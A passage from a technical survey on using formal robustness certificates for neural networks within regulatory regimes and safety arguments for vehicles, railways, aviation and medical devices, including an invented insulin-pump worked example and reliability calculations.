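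Vehicle approval has more legal force. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's attention. In countries that apply it, manufacturers need approval before they can sell cars with such a system. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The regulation covers the behavior of the whole vehicle and sets no limit on the sensitivity of any network inside it. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which went to the UN's vehicle forum in 2026, also relies on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service. The United States requires no equivalent approval before sale because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

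### Railways

Railway engineers have used formal proof for longer than most other engineers. Before the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998, its developers proved the safety-critical software correct with the B method, which derives a program from its specification in steps that a computer can check.

The European railway software standard EN 50128 (2011) highly recommends formal proof at its two highest safety levels, but engineers can use an approved combination of other techniques instead. It also advises against using AI to correct faults in any software with a safety level. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

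These recommendations are hard to apply to neural networks. The proofs for Line 14 show that a program meets a precise specification, such as that two trains never occupy the same section of track. A network that estimates braking distance could have such a specification, but one that detects people on the track could not. Railway standards do not set a certified radius to use instead.

European law also requires railways to assess the risk of significant technical changes. They can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the change with a similar system already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The first two routes are hard for a neural network because there are few accepted codes or similar systems. A certificate could support an explicit estimate by removing one cause of error, but the estimate would still need figures for how often the other causes occur.

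### A standard for the proofs themselves

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the only standard here devoted to formal methods for neural network robustness. It applies to every sector and describes how to choose, apply and manage these methods. The properties it covers include stability (whether the output stays the same over a region), sensitivity (how much the output varies over a region) and reachability, which the closed-loop proofs for aircraft rely on.

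The standard is voluntary and sets no thresholds. It can help a manufacturer and an assessor agree on what a certificate should state, including the region and the property. They still have to get the size of the region from measurements of the real system and the acceptable change in output from a safety analysis.

The following table shows where a certificate could be used under each text:

| Text | Sector | Requirement | Formal proof | Place for a certificate |
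|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI, including medical devices | Resilience to errors, faults and attacks | Not mentioned | Evidence of resistance to small input changes |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Aviation | Stability throughout the domain, robustness in adverse conditions | Named as an option | LM-12 for few inputs, LM-13 locally |
| NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Aviation | Verified performance and robustness | No general requirement | By agreement with EASA |
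| FAA roadmap and issue papers | Aviation | Means of compliance agreed by project | Not required | Evidence on sensitivity |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Aviation, up to level C | Assurance of the learning process and the model | No settled text | Depends on the final text |
| DO-333 with DO-330 | Airborne software | Sound analysis, trustworthy tools | Option that can replace some tests | Precedent for networks |
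| FDA guidance | Medical devices | Validated performance, controlled updates | Not required | Supporting evidence, acceptance test for updates |
| Medical Device Regulation | Medical devices | Repeatability, reliability, state-of-the-art verification | Not required | Part of the verification evidence |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Protection against faults | Recommended at the two highest levels | Limited, since the methods assume conventional software |
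| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Road vehicles | Control of hazards without faults, safety argument | Not required | Evidence for a narrow claim |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Road vehicles | Audit and tests of the whole vehicle | Not required | Supporting document in the audit |
| EN 50128, now EN 50716 | Railways | Techniques chosen by safety level | Highly recommended at the top levels in 2011 | Networks with a precise specification |
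| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | All | Method for assessing robustness | The subject of the standard | Defines what the certificate should state |

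## From a certificate to a safety argument

A certificate states a property of a mathematical function. A safety argument that uses it to reach a conclusion about harm to people needs a chain of further claims. If any of them is false, the conclusion does not follow, even if the proof is correct.

The invented insulin network from the medical case studies can show what this chain contains. A verifier has proved that the dose changes by at most 0.02 units for each mg/dL, for all glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL. To use that proof, the manufacturer of an insulin pump for adults would have to defend all of these claims:

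| Link | Claim | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Adults can tolerate a dose error of 0.3 units | Clinical data |
| Requirement on the network | Sensor error must not change a dose by more than 0.3 units | Analysis of the whole pump, including errors that add up over several doses |
| Formal property | A slope of at most 0.02 meets this requirement | Data showing that the sensor is never wrong by more than 15 mg/dL |
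| Region | Readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL cover the operational design domain | Records from real use, including faulty readings |
| Verifier | The proof is valid | Tool qualification or an independent check of the proof |
| Deployed program | The pump runs the function that the verifier analysed | Checks of file conversion, rounding and hardware |
| Monitor | The pump detects readings outside the region and responds safely | Tests of the monitor and the backup |

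The proof establishes only the limit on the slope. Everything in the right-hand column comes from measurements, tests, reviews and further analysis.

The best-known method for organising such claims about machine learning is AMLAS, which a University of York programme published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence. In the verification stage, developers must check every safety requirement by testing, formal verification or both, and the checks must be sufficiently independent of the development work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking.

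### From the hazard to the property

AMLAS requires developers who use formal verification to justify in writing that the proved property adequately represents the safety requirement. It warns that this is difficult for images. For example, a proof that a network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 gives little evidence of how the network performs in rain. According to AMLAS, such results are meaningful only when developers translate them into terms that matter in use, such as steering angles.

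Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, set out what a complete proof would involve. Let f be the network, e the code that converts real quantities into the network's inputs, u the code that converts its outputs back, and s the larger program that uses the result. The proof needs three statements:

- Ξ(f): the network has the property Ξ.
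- Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e) for every network g: any network with that property, together with the conversions, has a property Φ in real-world terms.
- Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)) for every component h: any component with the property Φ makes the whole program satisfy the safety property Ψ.

A neural network verifier proves only Ξ(f). Converting between physical units and the network's own scale can cause errors even when the conversion is simple. Suppose the insulin network expects the glucose reading divided by 400. A slope of 0.02 units per mg/dL is a slope of 8 on the network's scale, so the verifier must prove a bound of 8. If the pump's software divides by 100 instead, the certificate is still valid, but a slope of 8 now means 0.08 units per mg/dL. A sensor error of 15 mg/dL could then change the dose by up to 1.2 units instead of 0.3.

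Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Their example is a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. Verifiers usually allow every value in between, because treating the two cases separately is slower. They can then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to nothing in the real world.

### From the domain to the region

The region has to cover the operational design domain, so someone has to specify that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes using two tables of attributes and their permitted ranges. One describes the operating conditions of the whole system. The other covers the learned component in more detail and also records how the values are distributed. The paper points out that a domain description is complete only if it includes every attribute that matters for safety.

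A region can cover the full range of every input and still miss an attribute that the inputs don't describe. For example, a collision-avoidance network whose five inputs describe one intruder gives the same answer whether or not a second intruder is nearby, and a proof over all five inputs cannot reveal this problem.

If there are only a few inputs, certificates can cover the whole region. Suppose each of five inputs ranges from 0 to 1, and the engineers divide this five-dimensional cube into boxes with sides of 0.1. They need 10⁵, or 100,000, certificates, which take about 28 hours on a single processor at one second each. Halving the sides would multiply the number of boxes by 32. Images have far too many inputs for this approach. Halving each pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image gives about 10²³⁶ boxes. Good verifiers use larger boxes where the network is easy to analyse, but this cannot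 reduce the number enough.

Certificates around test points cover much less. A thousand boxes with sides of 0.1 fill at most 1% of the five-dimensional cube, and with sides of 0.02 they fill at most about three millionths. Volume can understate coverage in use, because the inputs that occur there may be concentrated near the test points. A manufacturer can measure that coverage by collecting inputs from real use and counting how many fall inside the certified boxes.

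Cordeiro and colleagues say that the set of images a network will encounter usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

### From the proof to the running device

Sirman and colleagues proved their result for the vancomycin network using a solver and Vehicle, a specification language that connects a network property to a theorem prover. Vehicle does not give the theorem prover a complete proof to check, and solvers like the one they used generally have no proof of soundness. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in either Vehicle or the solver could invalidate the result.

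The device may also run something other than the verified function. Verifiers usually read networks in the standard ONNX file format, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to this format as largely manual and unverified. The format does not fix the order of arithmetic operations, which can change the result through rounding. Software that runs the network may also merge layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% between devices once the tests included camera noise and image processing.

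One remedy is to verify the code that actually runs, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) proposes. But Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code.

### Watching for inputs outside the region

A certificate covers only inputs inside its region, so the device needs a way to detect inputs outside it. AMLAS requires developers to monitor the main assumptions during operation and to reduce the risk if one fails. In its example, a self-driving car uses a pedestrian detector that is suitable only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

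If the certified region is a box over five inputs, the monitor needs only ten comparisons, which engineers can check by conventional methods. More storage is needed for more complicated regions, such as the verified balls that Grese and Pasareanu proposed in SAFESCAD, a research project on shared control of cars.

This approach has two limitations. First, if the verified regions are small balls around images, almost every new image will fall outside them and trigger the alarm. AMLAS suggests instead monitoring whether inputs statistically resemble the training data, but that is an estimate and does not establish whether the certificate applies. Second, the monitor checks only the measured value. If a glucose sensor sticks at 120 mg/dL, its reading stays inside the certified range even as the patient's real glucose falls to 50.

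### The chain in probabilities

Suppose a certificate proves that the network gives the reference answer for every input in the certified region. The reference might be a table of instructions or a physical simulation. If the network gives a wrong output, either the input was outside the region, or it was inside and the reference answer was itself wrong. Therefore

P(wrong output) ≤ P(input outside the certified region) + P(reference answer wrong inside it).

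This assumes that the proof is valid and that the device runs the verified function. Doubts about either would add another term.

Data from real use can put an upper bound on the probability that an input falls outside the region. Suppose engineers collect 3,000 independent inputs and find that all of them are inside. By the same calculation as for the sampled bounds, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all inputs fall outside, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5%.

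The inputs must be independent for this to work. A network that runs once a second receives 3,000 inputs in a 50-minute flight, but they all come from the same route on the same day, so they may be closer to one observation of the weather than to 3,000.

Engineers need separate evidence to estimate the chance that the reference is wrong. If experts have to label 3,000 inputs to check the reference, the engineers could compare the network's outputs with those labels instead. If they found no errors, they would have the same 0.1% limit on wrong outputs without a certificate. A certificate adds more when the reference already has independent support, as a well-tested simulation does. Checking whether an input lies inside a box also requires no expert labels, so a manufacturer can do it for millions of inputs in service.

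With a monitor, an input outside the region need not produce a wrong action, because the device can switch to a safe backup. The calculation then depends on how often the monitor or the backup fails when the device needs it.

### One in a thousand and one in a billion

The usual limit for catastrophic aircraft failures is about one per billion flight hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that testing cannot establish such a low rate. By the same reasoning as above, it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

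The 0.1% applies to each input, while the aviation limit applies to each hour. At one input per second, 0.1% would allow an average of 3.6 inputs outside the region every hour. If each of those led to a catastrophe, the chance of an input falling outside the region would have to be below about 3 in 10 trillion to meet the aviation limit. But an input outside the region may still get a correct output, and most wrong outputs do not cause accidents. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires a model of how errors lead to accidents.

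AMLAS gives an example of a system that tolerates errors. A car needs to detect pedestrians with 80% accuracy but cannot achieve this in every frame, so it uses the majority result from a series of frames. If each frame were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same light, so their errors are likely to coincide. Certified stability can make this worse, because a network that is wrong about one frame will repeat the mistake on every later frame inside the certified region.

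Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss conservative Bayesian inference, a way to combine prior confidence in a component with its operating record. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component has no dangerous faults. If the component then handles 3,000 independent inputs without a failure, the chance of failure on the next input is at most about 1 in 76,000, even under the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10%. A certificate could help to justify the 90%, but only if the proved property rules out all the dangerous faults, which a sensitivity bound alone does not do.

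### Reliability from the operational profile

Some researchers prefer to estimate how often a network will fail in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in operation. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate the overall chance of a misclassification as

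λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the chance of a misclassification there. For example, suppose 99% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1% and the other 1% in cells with an error rate of 20%. The overall rate is about 0.3%, and two thirds of the errors come from the rare cells.

Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same true label. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that images with different labels in a dataset are always some minimum distance apart. For CIFAR-10, this distance is about 0.21 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, nearly seven times the 8/255 perturbation common in robustness tests. This supports the assumption that the true label does not change inside a certified neighbourhood, but only for images like those in the dataset.

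They tried the method on a synthetic problem with two inputs, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. They fitted a smooth curve to the data to estimate the operational profile and sampled each cell to estimate its error rate. From these they estimated an overall error rate of 0.49%, but the network's error rate on test data was 1.8%. On two other synthetic problems, the estimates were 0.83% and 0.52%, compared with test error rates of 8.0% and 0.79%.

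The method assumes that the data represent real use. If they do, the test error estimates the same quantity as the method, so the method's lower figures look too optimistic. One likely reason is that many cells contain no data. In those cells, the method takes the network's most frequent answer as the true label, so a consistent mistake counts as correct.

The published confidence limit for the first problem, 0.4899%, also looks too low. The paper's formula gives about 0.88% for the stated variance of 0.000004. The published limit would be right only if 0.000004 were the standard deviation.

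A verifier can contribute to this method by proving that the network gives the true label throughout a cell, which means the cell's error rate is zero. If the proof covers only part of the cell, the assessor can cautiously count the rest as wrong. This works with two inputs, where a box 90% as wide as the cell covers 81% of it. With 784 inputs, such a box covers about 10⁻³⁶ of the cell, so the proof is almost no use unless it covers the entire cell. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues' cells extend 0.1 from the centre in every pixel. That is more than three times 8/255, a distance at which networks trained for certification passed verification on only about a third of images.

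The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the operational profile from a compressed description of each image and evaluate only a sample of cells.

Engineers set a target for the network's failure rate by starting from the hazards of the whole system. A team of experts lists possible deviations and their consequences, and a fault tree shows which combinations of component failures would cause an accident. The engineers can then use the acceptable accident rate to work out how often the network may fail. Dong and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to set the acceptable rate for systems that learn, although French railway law, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

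### How much a proof should count

Kwiatkowska and Zhang consider provable guarantees essential for high-stakes decisions, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls standard testing insufficient for such decisions. The case for these guarantees is strongest for networks with few inputs, where the verified region can cover the whole input domain. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also expect regulated processes and clear accountability, and do not claim that proofs are sufficient.

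Critics object that the proved property often does not address the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that robustness is not what assurance needs to establish. A pedestrian detector is dangerous if it misses a pedestrian, and a proof that its answer is stable near a test image does not rule that out. Some verification researchers partly agree. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) says that the field has concentrated on a few properties, mainly local robustness, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) acknowledges that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network.

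Supporters can reply that this objection does not apply to every property. The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software wrote the properties for its networks, such as the rule that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This rule describes the hazard directly. CAISAR and Vehicle also let engineers state more complicated requirements than the standard competition format allows.

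Another reply is to replace the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" with graded properties. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) proposes this because some violations are marginal and others severe. Grading would make a failed proof more informative, but somebody still has to define which outputs are severe. For an image classifier, that requires knowing what is in the picture, so the original objection remains.

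Dong and colleagues object instead that perfect worst-case robustness is rarely achievable and also unnecessary, because every application accepts some risk. On this view, an assessor should ask how often a network fails rather than whether it can fail at all. Defenders of worst-case proofs reply that estimates of failure frequency are reliable only if the operational profile is accurate, and an attacker or a new group of patients can change it. A proof over a region holds whatever the distribution of inputs inside it. Still, neither approach can avoid the profile entirely, because the chance of an input falling outside the certified region also depends on it.

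Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend pursuing "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and would focus most of the effort outside the network. They argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, because nobody knows exactly how they work, and use other software to check or guard them while they run. The guard can often be conventional software, which engineers know how to assure.

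This argument for guards is convincing for components that no verifier can handle, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a perception system may itself need AI. A guard also needs a safe fallback, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Their premise is weaker for a small network with a proof over its whole domain, because engineers then know what it can and cannot output, even if they cannot explain its weights. Such a proof might allow a simpler guard, and a guard that checks for inputs outside a certified region depends on a proof to establish that region.

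### Keeping track of doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a way to combine such different kinds of evidence. Their standard for accepting a claim is "indefeasibility". Assessors actively look for reasons the claim might be false, called defeaters, and must examine any remaining doubts and make a conscious decision about them. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), no single measurement can express confidence in a case under this approach. A verified sensitivity bound and an estimated failure rate would therefore both count as evidence, but neither would settle the case alone.

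For the insulin pump, one defeater is that the sensor may be less accurate when glucose changes quickly. If new data show errors of up to 25 mg/dL during a rapid fall, the possible dose error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 units. The certificate would still be valid, but the manufacturer would need a more accurate sensor, a network with a smaller slope, or clinical evidence that adults can tolerate an error of 0.5 units.
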